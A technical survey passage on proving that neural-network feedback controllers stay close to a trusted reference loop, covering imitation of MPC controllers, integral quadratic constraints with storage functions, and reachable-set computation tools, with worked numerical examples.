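Zenati and Aouf state that the remainder ε satisfies |ε| ≤ κ₁|d| + κ₂|x̂| with both constants below 1. Finite constants exist whenever the offset is zero and both controllers have bounded slopes, but they need not be below 1. For the ReLU network above without its offset, if the reference starts at 3 with a zero command, the remainder is 1.95 × 2 = 3.9, which is 1.3 times the state. The later steps of their proof work with any finite constants, so the method still holds, but someone has to compute the constants for the actual network over the actual set of commands and states.

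### Networks that imitate predictive controllers

Engineers often train networks to imitate optimisation-based controllers such as *model predictive control* (MPC). At each step, MPC plans several actions ahead, applies the first one, and plans again.

Fabiani and Goulart (2021), in *Reliably-stabilizing piecewise-affine neural network controllers*, study ReLU networks that imitate MPC on a linear plant with known matrices and no plant error. They write the network's action as the MPC action plus an error e(x) at the learned loop's own state, so the loop becomes

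x⁺ = Ax + Bu_MPC(x) + Be(x)

where x⁺ is the state one step later. They prove two results about this error:

1. If its largest size over all permitted states is below a threshold, the loop converges to a neighbourhood of the resting point without breaking its limits, from a specified set of starting states.
2. If its Lipschitz constant near the resting point is below another threshold, the loop converges to the resting point itself.

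If both conditions hold and the neighbourhood is small enough, the loop converges to the resting point from every starting state in the set. Both quantities can be computed exactly for a ReLU network by solving mixed-integer linear programs, which are optimisation problems in which some variables must be whole numbers. This avoids the gaps left by checking only the points on a grid. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and Fabiani and Goulart note that networks that fail them can still behave well.

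A plant with one state shows why both conditions are useful. Let the loop under MPC be x⁺ = 0.5x. An error of at most 0.1 can hold the state up to 0.2 from zero. If the error is instead at most 0.4|x|, the state shrinks by at least 10% at every step and goes to zero.

The Lipschitz condition has the same weakness as the assumption about the origin. A constant error of 0.1 has a Lipschitz constant of zero, but the state still settles at 0.2. Convergence to zero therefore also requires e(0) = 0, which the lemma does not state. *Robust stabilization of polytopic systems via fast and reliable neural network-based approximations* (2022) makes this assumption explicit and requires the training to enforce it. It also extends the result about the largest error to uncertain linear plants, showing that the loop converges exponentially fast to a neighbourhood of the resting point if the error is small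 enough.

It is also possible to choose the tolerable error before training. Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues (2018), in *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees*, design an MPC that can withstand any error of up to η in its own actions, and then train a network to stay within η of it. The plant can be nonlinear, but its model has to be exact. Their theorem also assumes the following:

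1. A feedback law exists that brings nearby motions of the plant together at a steady rate.
2. An error in the action moves the next state by at most a known multiple of that error.
3. η is small enough that one step's error leaves the plant where the feedback law still works.
4. Near the resting point there is a set of states, the *terminal set*, in which a simpler controller can safely take over.

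The MPC leaves room for future errors by planning within tighter limits than the real ones. It reduces the permitted range k steps ahead by the fraction ε(1 − rᵏ)/(1 − r). Here ε is proportional to η, and r is the factor by which differences shrink at each step. With ε = 0.02 and r = 0.8, the reduction is 2% one step ahead, 3.6% two steps ahead, and never more than 10%. Under these assumptions, the loop always stays within its real limits and converges to a set around the resting point.

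Proving that a trained network stays within η everywhere is difficult, so Hertneck and colleagues test it statistically. They simulate the learned loop from random starting states and count a run as a success only if the error stays within η at every state visited before the terminal set. The test accounts for feedback because the network's own actions determine which states are visited. Hoeffding's inequality then bounds the likely gap between the observed and true success rates. If about 26,500 independent runs all succeed, the engineer can claim with 99% confidence that at least 99% of runs from the same distribution would succeed. This is weaker than a certificate for every starting state, because up to one run in a hundred could still exceed η.

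These theorems guarantee that the learned loop stays within its limits or comes to rest, but they do not directly bound its distance from the path the MPC would have taken. The engineer may not need that bound if the limits already describe everything unsafe, such as the position of the wall. Otherwise, the engineer needs a separate argument about ζ.

### Imitation without a model of the plant

All of these results use a model of the plant. In much of robot learning, nobody has equations for the plant, and the network is trained only on recordings of an expert's states and actions. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) ask how much the imitation error on such recordings can grow when the network controls the plant. They assume the learner has no further access to the plant or the expert.

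One of their results is positive and resembles the one-state bound. Suppose the learned loop is itself stable in a strong sense: the effect of any change in the starting state or the actions on later states is at most C times the size of the change, multiplied by ρ for each step that has passed, with ρ < 1. Suppose also that the network's Lipschitz constant is L. Then the difference in expected total cost between the learned loop and the expert is at most

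C(2 + L)/(1 − ρ)

times the total imitation error on the expert's states, for any cost that changes by at most one unit per unit of state or action. With C = 1, ρ = 0.9 and L = 3, the factor is 50. It doesn't grow with the length of the task.

The difficulty is making sure the learned loop is stable. Simchowitz and colleagues construct families of tasks in which the plant is stable both on its own and under the expert. The expert is smooth and deterministic, and some algorithm can make the imitation error small. But for any algorithm that produces a similarly smooth network, possibly with added random noise that doesn't depend on the state, at least one task in the family gives an error proportional to 1.05ᴴ times the achievable imitation error, up to a ceiling, where H is the number of steps. This factor is about 130 over 100 steps and about 17,000 over 200. Loosening the limits on the network's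 slope and curvature lowers the ceiling.

The proof relies on plants that look alike in the recordings but need opposite control actions. As a simple illustration, suppose one plant follows x⁺ = 0.5x + u and the other follows x⁺ = 0.5x − u. The expert for the first uses u = −x and the expert for the second uses u = x, so each multiplies its plant's state by −0.5 at every step, and the state decays to zero. If each expert controls the other plant, the state grows by a factor of 1.5 at every step. Either plant would be stable with no control, but Simchowitz and colleagues design their tasks so that doing nothing imitates the expert poorly.

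They point out that the argument depends on the learner not knowing the plant. A learner who knows it can choose only among networks that stabilise it, which removes the exponential growth. A keep-close analysis has this advantage because it uses a plant model with stated errors, against which the network's slope can be checked. If the sign of B were uncertain in that model, as in the pair above, the analysis would have to cover both plants, and neither expert would pass.

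They also show that if the plant may be unstable on its own, no method of this kind can always avoid exponential growth, whatever form the controller takes. But if the expert's recordings are spread out enough, ordinary supervised training can limit the growth. The one-state example suggests why the spread matters, since recordings that stop at x = 1 can't reveal the weak slope beyond it, while at x = 1.25 the ReLU network's error is already 0.59, almost six times the permitted 0.1.

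## Proving a bound with quadratic constraints and a storage function

In the one-state loop, comparing an outward push with an inward pull was enough to bound the deviation. A loop with several states has no single pull, and the arm with a changing slope showed that checking each slope separately can miss a growing deviation. For such loops, Zenati and Aouf use *integral quadratic constraints* (IQCs) to replace the plant error and the uncertain part of the imitation error with inequalities. They then use a *storage function*, a non-negative function of the state that can grow only as fast as the inputs allow, to turn these inequalities into a bound over time.

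### Writing a sector as a matrix

Take a component with input p and output q that lies in the sector [a, b], with a < b. The differences q − ap and bp − q never have opposite signs, so their product is never negative:

(q − ap)(bp − q) = −ab p² + (a + b)pq − q² ≥ 0

In matrix form this is vᵀMv ≥ 0, where v = (p, q) and M has the rows (−ab, (a + b)/2) and ((a + b)/2, −1).

The arm's gravity error δ = 10(θ − sin θ) lies between 0 and 0.46θ while the angle θ stays within 0.53 radian. In place of the sine function, the proof uses the quadratic constraint 0.46θδ − δ² ≥ 0, whose matrix has rows (0, 0.23) and (0.23, −1). At 0.5 radian, the error is 0.206 and the left side is 0.005, so the constraint holds narrowly.

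Sometimes the engineer knows only a bound on the size of an error, |q| ≤ κ|p|. This bound defines the sector from −κ to κ, and its matrix has the rows (κ², 0) and (0, −1).

### Constraints with memory

The sector inequality holds at every moment, so its integral up to any time is also non-negative. For components with memory, only the integral may work. If the request to the slowly responding motor from before suddenly drops to zero, the torque takes a moment to follow. The error is then nonzero while the input is zero, which no sector allows. But up to any time T, the error has no more energy than the request:

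∫₀ᵀ (p² − q²) dt ≥ 0

A limit that depends on frequency is tighter, as explained earlier, and a *filter* builds such a limit into the constraint. A filter is a linear system that processes p and q, and its output r takes their place:

∫₀ᵀ rᵀMr dt ≥ 0

For the motor, a suitable filter removes most of a slow request, and the constraint limits the error's energy to the energy of the filtered request. The filter adds a state, which makes the later calculation larger.

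A *hard* IQC holds up to every finite time T. A *soft* one is only guaranteed over all time. A component that follows its input with a lag, dq/dt = p − q, starting from zero, shows the difference. The expression pq − q² equals q dq/dt, which is the rate of change of q²/2, so

∫₀ᵀ (pq − q²) dt = q(T)²/2 ≥ 0

for every T, and this constraint is hard. If the input has finite energy, q eventually dies away and the integral over all time is exactly zero. The reversed constraint, ∫ (q² − pq) dt ≥ 0, is therefore also true over all time. But if the engineer stops at a time when q is not zero, the reversed integral is negative, so that constraint is only soft.

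Zenati and Aouf need hard constraints because their proof stops at an arbitrary time. They split a frequency-dependent weighting, the *multiplier*, into a filter and a constant matrix M. One split of a multiplier may give a hard constraint while another split of the same multiplier does not, so the engineer has to check the particular filter and matrix, not just the multiplier.

### The extended system

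Let η = (d, x̂) contain the command and the reference state, and let J be the matrix of derivatives of the imitation error at the origin. Substituting the controller-error split into the deviation equation gives

dζ/dt = (A + BΛ)ζ + BJη + Bε + B̃δ

Here ε is what remains of the imitation error after subtracting the linear part Jη. Only δ and ε are unknown, and each has its own constraint. For ε, the bound |ε| ≤ κ|η| gives a block-diagonal matrix with blocks κ²I and −I.

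The plant error depends on the learned loop's output y, which does not appear in this equation. But y = z + ŷ, and the reference output ŷ is a known combination of d and x̂, so we can write the constraint on δ in terms of z and η instead of y. For the arm, the gravity error's input is the reference angle plus the deviation.

Now collect the two unknown errors in q = (δ, ε), and put ζ and the states of any filters into one long vector χ. The result is the *extended system*:

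dχ/dt = Fχ + G₁q + G₂η

r = H₁χ + E₁₁q + E₁₂η

z = H₂χ + E₂₁q + E₂₂η

It starts at χ = 0. The reference signals η go in, the deviation z comes out, and r is the signal in the constraint. F contains A + BΛ, so it changes with the network slope. (Anyone programming this should follow the derivation in the article's appendix. The matrix for G₁ in the main text leaves out the terms through which δ and ε drive their own filters.)

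### The theorem for the energy gain

The storage function is V = χᵀPχ, where P is a symmetric matrix that makes V non-negative. It can depend on the slope parameter s, which consists of the command and the point c from the mean-value theorem. The first theorem requires a matrix P and a positive number λ such that

2χᵀP(Fχ + G₁q + G₂η) + χᵀ(∂P)χ + |z|²/γ² + λrᵀMr − |η|² < 0

for all χ, q and η that are not all zero, and for all permitted values and rates of change of s. The term ∂P is the rate at which P changes as s moves.

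The left side is quadratic in χ, q and η, so the condition means that a certain symmetric matrix is negative definite. This is a *linear matrix inequality* (LMI), because P, λ and 1/γ² enter the matrix linearly. For given slopes, a standard solver can search for the P and λ that minimize γ.

The proof is short. The first two terms add up to dV/dt, so along every motion of the extended system

dV/dt ≤ |η|² − |z|²/γ² − λrᵀMr

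Integrating from 0 to T, with V = 0 at the start, gives

V(T) + (1/γ²)∫₀ᵀ |z|² dt + λ∫₀ᵀ rᵀMr dt ≤ ∫₀ᵀ |η|² dt

V(T) is non-negative, and so is the constraint integral because the constraint is hard. Dropping both leaves

∫₀ᵀ |z|² dt ≤ γ² ∫₀ᵀ |η|² dt

Letting T grow gives ‖z‖₂ ≤ γN, where N is the denominator √(‖d‖₂² + ‖x̂‖₂²). This bound is strict because the inequality in the theorem is strict. Since the inequality holds at every T, it also implies that the deviation has finite energy, so the proof doesn't need to assume this.

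### The theorem for the energy-to-peak gain

The second theorem removes |z|²/γ² from the condition, so the same steps give V(T) ≤ ∫₀ᵀ |η|² dt. It then adds a second matrix inequality, which ensures that

|z|² ≤ σ² χᵀPχ

at every moment. Together they give |z(T)|² ≤ σ² ∫₀ᵀ |η|² dt. The deviation at time T is therefore at most σ times the square root of the energy that the reference signals have used up to then, and it never exceeds σN.

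The second step requires z to depend on χ alone, but the extended system also lets q and η affect z directly. Zenati and Aouf do not state this restriction. It makes no difference when the output is an angle, a position or a velocity, as in their examples. If the output includes the torque, a very large, brief command can make the two torques differ greatly even though the command has almost no energy. In general, no finite σ exists for such an output, so limiting the difference in torque requires a peak bound instead.

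### Both gains by hand

Take the earlier plant dx/dt = x + u, with no plant error, and suppose that 1 + Λ stays between −2.5 and −1.5. The imitation error is now at most 0.1 times the size of the reference signals, |α| ≤ 0.1|η|. Treating all of it as the remainder gives

dζ/dt = (1 + Λ)ζ + ε, with ε² ≤ 0.01|η|²

No filter is needed, so χ is just ζ. For the energy gain, choose V = 150ζ². Since 1 + Λ is at most −1.5,

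dV/dt ≤ −450ζ² + 300ζε

The square (15ζ − 10ε)² is never negative, so 300ζε is at most 225ζ² + 100ε². Hence

dV/dt ≤ −225ζ² + 100ε² ≤ −225ζ² + |η|²

Integrating gives 225‖ζ‖₂² ≤ N², so the energy gain is 1/15, or about 0.067. The coefficient 100 on ε² is the theorem's λ.

To bound the peak of |ζ|, we use V = 300ζ². The same steps, with the square (30ζ − 10ε)², give dV/dt ≤ 100ε² ≤ |η|². Integrating from 0 to T gives 300ζ(T)² ≤ ∫₀ᵀ |η|² dt, so σ = 1/√300 ≈ 0.058.

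The value of γ cannot be improved using these facts alone. If the slope stays at its weakest value and the operator holds a command for a long time, an imitation error of exactly 0.1|η| brings the ratio as close to 0.067 as one likes. (The earlier peak bound was also 0.067. In both cases the number is 0.1/1.5, because a single lag has the same energy gain and peak-to-peak gain.)

The bound from σ is most useful for short runs. Suppose both loops start at zero and the operator holds the command at 1. The bound on the deviation is then 0.068 after one second and 0.25 after ten. Comparing the push with the pull gives a constant bound of 0.094 for the same loop, since |η| never exceeds √2. The bound from σ is therefore tighter only for about the first 1.7 seconds.

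### Adding a plant error

Allowing a plant error δ of at most 0.2|x| adds a second constraint, 0.04(x̂ + ζ)² − δ² ≥ 0. Both published theorems multiply all the constraints by the same λ. With the two constraints written as here, the best γ is about 0.255. Giving each constraint its own weight is equally valid and lowers γ to 0.231. The engineer can get the same effect within the published theorems by first rescaling one constraint, because a positive multiple of a true constraint is still true.

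Some of the remaining bound comes from treating d and x̂ as independent inputs in the extended system. The value 0.231 corresponds to a reference state that stays at a constant nonzero value while the command is zero. The reference model cannot do this, since its state follows 2d − 2x̂. If both loops start at zero, x̂ never has more energy than d, and using this fact lowers γ to about 0.186. Adding the reference model's equation to the extended system would let the solver use this information, but would make the calculation larger.

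### Slopes that jump

A matrix P that changes with s can give a tighter bound than a constant one, but the theorem then needs limits on how fast s changes. Such limits are not obviously available, because the mean-value point c can jump, as explained earlier, and s also includes the command, which jumps whenever the operator gives an ordinary step command. Averaging the slope along the line removes the problem with c, but the command still jumps.

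A constant P avoids both problems. The term ∂P disappears, and the proof holds however abruptly the slope changes. The cost is that one P has to work for every slope in the range. Take the earlier example of the arm with a changing slope, but with a general damping g in place of 0.2:

d²z/dt² = −kz − g dz/dt

where k is again between 1 and 9. If k can change at the worst possible moments, the deviation is certain to die away only for damping above about 1.25. A constant P exists only for damping above 2. For damping between 1.25 and 2, the deviation therefore always dies away, but no constant P can prove it.

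If P is constant and the output does not include the control action, the slope Λ enters the inequality linearly. If the engineer also knows a separate range for each entry of Λ, it is enough to check the corners, where every entry is at one of its limits. The lander network has three outputs and six inputs, so Λ has 18 entries and 2¹⁸, or 262,144, corners. Treating the variation in Λ as another constrained error avoids checking each corner, but may give a looser bound.

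### Staying where the bounds hold

The theorems require the slope limits and the constraints to hold throughout the run. If the engineer has checked them only in a region, the first-exit argument can show that the system stays in that region, using the energy-to-peak bound to limit the deviation. The bound's output must then include every state that defines the region.

In the one-state example, that argument works as long as the bound on the deviation is below 0.25. With the command held at 1, the bound from σ stays below 0.25 for about 9.7 seconds, but the constant limit of 0.094 satisfies the condition for all time. The engineer should therefore use the peak argument here to show that the loop stays in the region, and then the first theorem to get γ.

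### The size of the remainder

The constant κ that bounds the remainder need not be below 1, as explained earlier, and it can grow with the region. For example, take the network

π(d, x) = −5x + 2 tanh x + 2d

The network's slope at the origin is −3, the same as the trusted controller's, so the imitation error is the remainder, 2(tanh x̂ − x̂). Its magnitude is at most 0.48|x̂| for reference states within ±1. The ratio of this magnitude to |x̂| rises to 1.34 at |x̂| = 3 and approaches 2 for larger states.

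A large κ can make the resulting bound too loose to be useful. In the one-state example with the weakest slope of −1.5, γ equals κ/1.5, so a κ of 1.34 would give γ = 0.89. The deviation's energy norm could then be almost as large as N.

### When the loops start apart

If the loops start in different states, V is not zero at the start, and its initial value stays in the inequality:

‖z‖₂² ≤ γ²(N² + V(0))

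In the one-state example with P = 150, an initial difference of 0.1 gives V(0) = 1.5. With a zero command and the reference at rest, the bound on the deviation's energy norm is 0.082. The true value is 0.058 in the worst case, because the deviation shrinks at a rate of at least 1.5 per second. The bound on the peak is 0.1, which is exact because the deviation is largest at the start. The keep-close theorems can cover an uncertain starting state if the engineer adds the V(0) term, but the bound is then no longer a pure ratio.

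### ReLU networks and digital controllers

Zenati and Aouf name two limits of their method. The mean-value theorem requires a differentiable network, which excludes ReLU networks, and the analysis assumes that the controller acts continuously. They suggest treating ReLU networks as systems that switch between modes.

A simpler extension may be enough for ReLU networks. They are piecewise linear, so the change in a network's action along a line is still an average of slopes multiplied by ζ. The jumps in these slopes don't matter when P is constant. If the network has a corner at the origin, the linear part Jη may not exist, but the engineer can put the whole imitation error into the remainder, as in the hand calculation.

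The assumption of continuous action is harder to remove. A digital controller measures the state, computes an action and holds it until the next measurement. In the one-state loop with a network slope of −3.5, holding the action for h seconds multiplies the deviation by 3.5 − 2.5eʰ at each step. For h = 0.1, the factor is 0.74 and the deviation shrinks. For h = 0.6, it is −1.06, so the deviation changes sign and grows at every step. The continuous-time certificate does not depend on h, so it is the same in both cases. An engineer using a digital controller must therefore also show that the sampling is fast enough, or analyze the loop in discrete time.

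### Constraining every unit

Yin and colleagues work in discrete time and apply IQCs at a finer level, collecting the inputs and outputs of all the network's units and writing a sector constraint for each unit. The network's remaining operations are multiplication and addition, which the matrix inequality represents exactly.

Any tanh unit lies in the sector from 0 to 1, but that sector is often too wide to prove convergence. For example, suppose the loop is x⁺ = 1.2x − tanh x, where x⁺ is the state one step later. The sector also contains a unit whose output is always zero, which would let the state grow by 20% at every step. If x stays within ±4, however, tanh x is at least 0.249 times x in magnitude. The loop then multiplies the state by a factor between 0.2 and about 0.95, so it converges from every starting point within ±4. The true limit on the starting point's magnitude is just below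 5, where tanh x exactly cancels the growth.

For a larger network, Yin and colleagues choose an interval for the input to each first-layer unit and compute the resulting intervals layer by layer, which gives a local sector for each unit. One matrix inequality ensures that a storage function decreases at every step while the sectors are valid. Further inequalities, one for each first-layer unit, keep these inputs within their chosen intervals throughout the ellipsoid where the storage function is at most 1. A state that starts in the ellipsoid therefore stays there, and the sectors remain valid. This part of the proof serves the same purpose as the first-exit argument, which the keep-close theorems leave to the engineer.

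Widening the intervals leaves room for a larger ellipsoid but loosens the sectors, which may make the inequality impossible to satisfy. The paper suggests trying a range of widths and keeping the one that gives the largest ellipsoid.

They tested the method on two networks, each with two layers of 32 tanh units and trained by reinforcement learning. One balances an inverted pendulum with limited motor torque. The proof assumes that the pendulum stays within 0.73 radian of upright and the first-layer inputs within ±0.1, and both assumptions hold throughout the ellipsoid. The other network steers a car at 28 metres per second, and its analysis also allows for unmodelled steering dynamics with an energy gain of up to 0.1.

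### Using the slope of each unit

A sector permits a unit to behave differently each time it receives the same input. It allows, for instance, an output of 0.1 for an input of 1 at one step and an output of 1 for the same input at the next, which no fixed curve can produce. Yin and colleagues rule out many such cases with an *off-by-one* IQC, which links each step to the previous one. For a unit with input vₖ, output wₖ and a slope between 0 and 1, starting from zero, it says that

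Σ wₖ[(vₖ − wₖ) − (vₖ₋₁ − wₖ₋₁)] ≥ 0

for every number of steps. In the impossible example, the two terms are 0.09 and −0.9, so the sum is negative. For a real tanh unit with inputs of 2 and then 1, the terms are about 1.00 and −0.61. The second term is negative, but the sum is not, so this is a hard constraint that does not hold at each step separately.

In the steering example, adding the off-by-one constraints raised the determinant of P⁻¹ for the vehicle's states from 3.2 × 10⁵ to 1.1 × 10⁶. The ellipsoid's volume is proportional to the square root of this determinant, so it grew by a factor of about 1.9. Yin and colleagues describe the volume as proportional to the determinant itself, which would give a factor of 3.4. The inequality also remained solvable for first-layer inputs of up to 1.4, compared with 0.67 for the sector constraints alone.

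The improvement requires more computation, because each unit's filter adds a state. In the steering example, the filters add 64 states to the vehicle's four, so P grows from 10 independent entries to 2,346.

### How large the calculation becomes

The size of the keep-close inequality does not depend on the number of hidden units, because the network enters it only through Λ and the remainder. Without filters, P has 3 independent entries for the arm and 21 for the lander, though their networks have 13 and 120 hidden units. The whole matrix is 7 by 7 for the arm and 18 by 18 for the lander. For a large network, most of the work is finding reliable limits on its slope and remainder, and loose limits make γ loose however well the solver performs.

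Zenati and Aouf solve their examples with IQClab, a MATLAB toolbox for this type of analysis. Neither they nor Yin and colleagues report solving times, so readers cannot tell from these papers how the two approaches compare in speed. Zenati and Aouf also do not compare γ with the largest ratio that a search for bad cases could find. That comparison would show how loose their bounds are.

Replacing the network with a separate range for each slope also loses information. Suppose the arm's controller has one tanh unit, u = tanh(θ − 4ω), whose curve has a slope between 0.8 and 1 in the region of interest. The slope of u with respect to the angle θ is then between 0.8 and 1, and its slope with respect to the speed ω is between −4 and −3.2. Both slopes come from the same unit, so the speed slope is always −4 times the angle slope. Constraints on the unit itself preserve this relationship, while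 separate ranges also allow impossible combinations, such as an angle slope of 1 with a speed slope of −3.2.

The two approaches could be combined, because the difference π(d, x) − π(d, x̂) compares the same network at two states, and the incremental constraints of Wang, Seiler and colleagues describe such differences. Replacing Λ with these constraints in the extended system would retain the connections between slopes, and their layer-by-layer splitting might keep the calculation manageable for deep networks. The imitation error at the reference state would still need its own bound.

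### Uncertain matrices and stability margins

Later work has extended the activation-level approach to other plant errors. Zhang and Xu base their test for uncertain plant matrices on the inequality of Yin and colleagues. That inequality contains products of the matrices, so they first rewrite it in an equivalent linear form, which their check of extreme combinations requires. Whenever one of their three faster conditions has a solution, the other two do as well. An engineer can therefore choose the fastest without losing any certificate the others would give.

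IQCs can also guide training. In *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers*, Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler (2024) train networks that must guarantee a *disk margin*, a stability margin that allows the strength and timing of the control action to change together. With a symmetric disk margin of 0.5, for example, the loop stays stable when the control action is multiplied by any constant from 0.6 to 1.67. Separate margins for strength and timing can be misleading, because a loop with large margins of both kinds may become unstable after a tiny change in both at once.

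They describe the change in the control action by a limit on its energy gain, and each unit by the sector from 0 to 1. Their training alternates between two steps:

1. Reinforcement learning improves the controller's reward.
2. If the new controller has no certificate for the required margin, a solver replaces it with a nearby one that does.

The second step is difficult because the controller's weights and the matrix in the storage function multiply each other. Junnarkar and colleagues use a change of variables that removes most of these products, so a standard solver can adjust the weights and the matrix together. The method works in continuous time and also covers ReLU units, since the constraints do not require derivatives. The networks have no biases, which keeps the resting point at zero.

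A disk margin shows that the loop remains stable, but not that it stays near a reference. The method also changes the weights to produce a certified controller, whereas a keep-close analysis leaves them unchanged. An engineer who is free to retrain could first train for a margin and then bound the deviation of the finished network.

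## Proving a bound by computing reachable sets

A storage function gives a single bound for a whole run. An engineer can instead follow every possible motion of the loop forward, one control period at a time, and find how far apart the learned loop and the reference could be at each moment.

### From one set to the next

A *reachable set* contains every state a loop can occupy at a given time, for all permitted starting states, commands and plant errors. Maler explains in *Algorithmic Verification of Continuous and Hybrid Systems* (2014) that computing such sets can sometimes replace an infinite number of simulations.

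For a nonlinear plant with a network controller, finding the exact set is generally intractable, as *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) notes. Tools therefore compute an *enclosure*, a larger set with a simple shape, such as a box, that certainly contains the exact one:

1. Start with a set that contains every permitted starting state.
2. Enclose all the actions that the network can produce over this set.
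3. Advance the plant's equations over one control period with these actions, and enclose every state the plant can reach.
4. Repeat from step 2 with the new set.

If one enclosure contains every reachable state, so does the next, and by induction so do all later ones. The loop is therefore safe up to the final time if no enclosure touches the unsafe set. If an enclosure touches it, either the loop is unsafe or the enclosure is too large. The method in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) therefore returns either PROVEN or UNKNOWN.

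Take the earlier plant dx/dt = x + u, and suppose the controller updates its action every 0.1 seconds and holds it in between. Over one period the state becomes

x⁺ = 1.105x + 0.105u

With the trusted controller, u = −3x + 2d, the closed loop is x⁺ = 0.790x + 0.210d. If the state starts within ±1 and the command stays within ±1, the state also stays within ±1.

A tool that keeps only the range of the actions, −5 to 5, gets a very different result. It calculates that the next state could be as large as 1.63, and its box keeps growing, reaching about ±50 after one second. This bound is correct but useless because it includes impossible cases, such as an action of +5 at x = 1, where the controller's action never exceeds −1. *Neural Network Verification in Control* (2021) criticises some earlier methods for assuming, as this tool does, that a network could produce its extreme outputs at every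 state.

### Straight lines around a network

To preserve the link between state and action, tools enclose the network between two linear functions of its input. For example, take the earlier network

π(d, x) = −5x + 2 tanh x + 2d

For x within ±1, tanh x is always within 0.063 of 0.8x, so the action is within 0.126 of −3.4x + 2d. Putting this into the plant's equation gives

x⁺ = 0.748x + 0.210d + e, with |e| ≤ 0.0133

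The next state is therefore within ±0.972, and the learned loop also stays within ±1.

In a larger network, each unit gets its own pair of lines. CROWN, a widely used method, works backward from the output to the input, replacing each unit with whichever of its lines keeps the bound valid. This works for ReLU, sigmoid and tanh units.

The lines fit much better over a narrow range. For x within ±0.5, a suitable line is within about 0.01 of tanh x, and the error is six times as large if the range is twice as wide. Tools therefore often split the starting set into small pieces and analyse each one separately, although this takes more computation.

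### Polynomials for the plant's motion

Most plants are nonlinear, and many tools handle this with *Taylor models*. A Taylor model is a polynomial plus an interval that contains the polynomial's error. For arm angles up to 0.53 radian, for instance, the gravity term 10 sin θ equals 10θ − (5/3)θ³ plus an error of at most 0.0035.

To follow the motion over time, a tool substitutes a guessed trajectory into the plant's equation and integrates to get a better one. For dx/dt = x, the guess x₀ becomes x₀(1 + t) and then x₀(1 + t + t²/2). The tool then adds an assumed error interval to this polynomial and integrates again. If |x₀| is at most 1 and t is at most 0.1, an assumed error of at most 0.0002 gives a new error of at most 0.000187. Because the new error fits inside the assumed interval, a fixed-point theorem guarantees that the true trajectory stays within 0.0002 of the polynomial. The guarantee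 covers the whole 0.1 seconds, which matters because an arm could touch a wall between two controller updates.

Taylor polynomials can fail on wide sets because they are built around a single point. Xie and Alanwar illustrate this with 1/(1 + 25x²) for x between −1 and 1. The degree-10 Taylor enclosure is about 30 million times as wide as the true range, and a higher degree makes it wider. They instead fit a Chebyshev polynomial to the whole interval and get an enclosure 1.3 times as wide as the true range. Their certificates cover the motion only at the control steps, so a continuous-time plant would need additional error terms.

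### Running the two loops together

Enclosing the learned loop and the reference model separately and then subtracting the enclosures can overestimate the deviation, even when the loops are identical. Suppose both contain the trusted controller, start in the same state and receive the same command, so the deviation is always zero. If each enclosure is the interval from −1 to 1, subtraction gives a bound of 2 because it includes the impossible case where one state is 1 while the other is −1.

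The two loops therefore have to run as one *joint system* with the state (x, x̂) and a single command. If the tool then encloses the pair in a box, the bound can still be too loose, because the square from −1 to 1 in both directions contains the point (1, −1), where the states differ by 2. The simplest remedy is to use the reference state x̂ and the state difference ζ as the variables. In the identical loops, ζ starts at zero and follows ζ⁺ = 0.790ζ, so even a computation with boxes gives ζ = 0 at every step.

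For the tanh network, subtracting the reference's equation from the enclosure of the learned loop gives

ζ⁺ = 0.748ζ − 0.042x̂ + e, with |e| ≤ 0.0133

The command cancels out, and since |x̂| is at most 1, the deviation is at most 0.055 after one step and 0.21 after one second, and it never exceeds 0.22. The true worst-case values are 0.050, 0.15 and 0.16, respectively. Subtracting separately computed enclosures would give a bound of 1.97 after the first step. A bounded plant error can be added to the joint equation as another unknown.

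The same problem arises when comparing two networks without a plant. *ReluDiff* (2020) describes how analysing them separately loses the relationship between their inputs and produces extremely large errors. *NeuroDiff* (2020) instead bounds the difference between corresponding units, layer by layer. Both methods give the two networks the same input, but in a feedback loop the inputs differ as soon as the states do, so a joint analysis of two network-controlled loops would have to allow for different inputs. If the reference controller is linear, only one network needs enclosing.

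The engineer doesn't need to join the loops if there is only one command and one starting state. The reference trajectory is then a known curve, which the engineer can subtract from the enclosure of the learned loop at each moment. *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* (2025) describes training networks using tubes around a nominal trajectory, which is also a known curve.

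### Faster enclosures on a graphics processor

*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning* (Shen and Chou, May 2026) presents DiffReach, a tool that alternates between bounding the network with CROWN and advancing the plant with Taylor models. Earlier tools with this structure typically convert the Taylor model into a box before passing it to the network, which discards the relationships between the state variables. DiffReach avoids this by giving the network's upper and lower linear bounds the same slope, so the network's output is again a Taylor model. It also restricts the polynomials to a fixed, nearly linear form, which lets a graphics processor handle many sets at once.

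Shen and Chou used networks with two hidden layers of 64 units or three of 96 for a drone and for a robot that pushes a T-shaped block. They also tested larger systems and compared the widths of the enclosures with those of 100,000 simulated runs:

| System | State variables | Simulated time | Computing time | Enclosure width ÷ sampled width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six linked drones | 72 | 2 s | 0.20 s | 1.37 on average, for positions |
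| Arm with ten joints | 40 | 1 s | 0.05 s | 1.75 and 1.96 in the two directions of the tip |
| The same arm, 512 pieces | 40 | 1 s | 0.39 s | 1.53 and 1.44 |

Samples can miss the extremes, so the enclosures may be closer to the true sets than these ratios suggest.

Reachable sets are harder to bound tightly over longer runs. For a single drone with a network controller, the median enclosure had 1.9 times the sampled volume over the basic horizon and 18.6 times over a horizon five times as long. These figures exclude the 42% of runs in which the enclosure became infinite. Splitting the starting set into eight pieces reduced the longer-horizon ratio to 6.2 and the share of infinite enclosures to 24%.

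DiffReach can also calculate how the size of an enclosure depends on the network's weights. Shen and Chou used this to penalise large enclosures during training, and got much tighter ones with only slightly worse performance. When the plant model is itself a trained network, the guarantee applies to that model, so an engineer still has to add a bound on the difference between the model and the real robot.

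### What the 2026 competition tools can prove

Developers of reachability tools compare them every year on a common set of problems. In July 2026, Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, published the latest results for loops with network controllers. Four tools attempted 12 benchmarks, some of which have several versions:

| Tool | Versions proved | Versions disproved | Undecided |
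|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | 14 | 7 | 2 |
| CROWN-Reach | 14 | 7 | 1 |
| JuliaReach | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| immrax | 4 | 2 | 0 |

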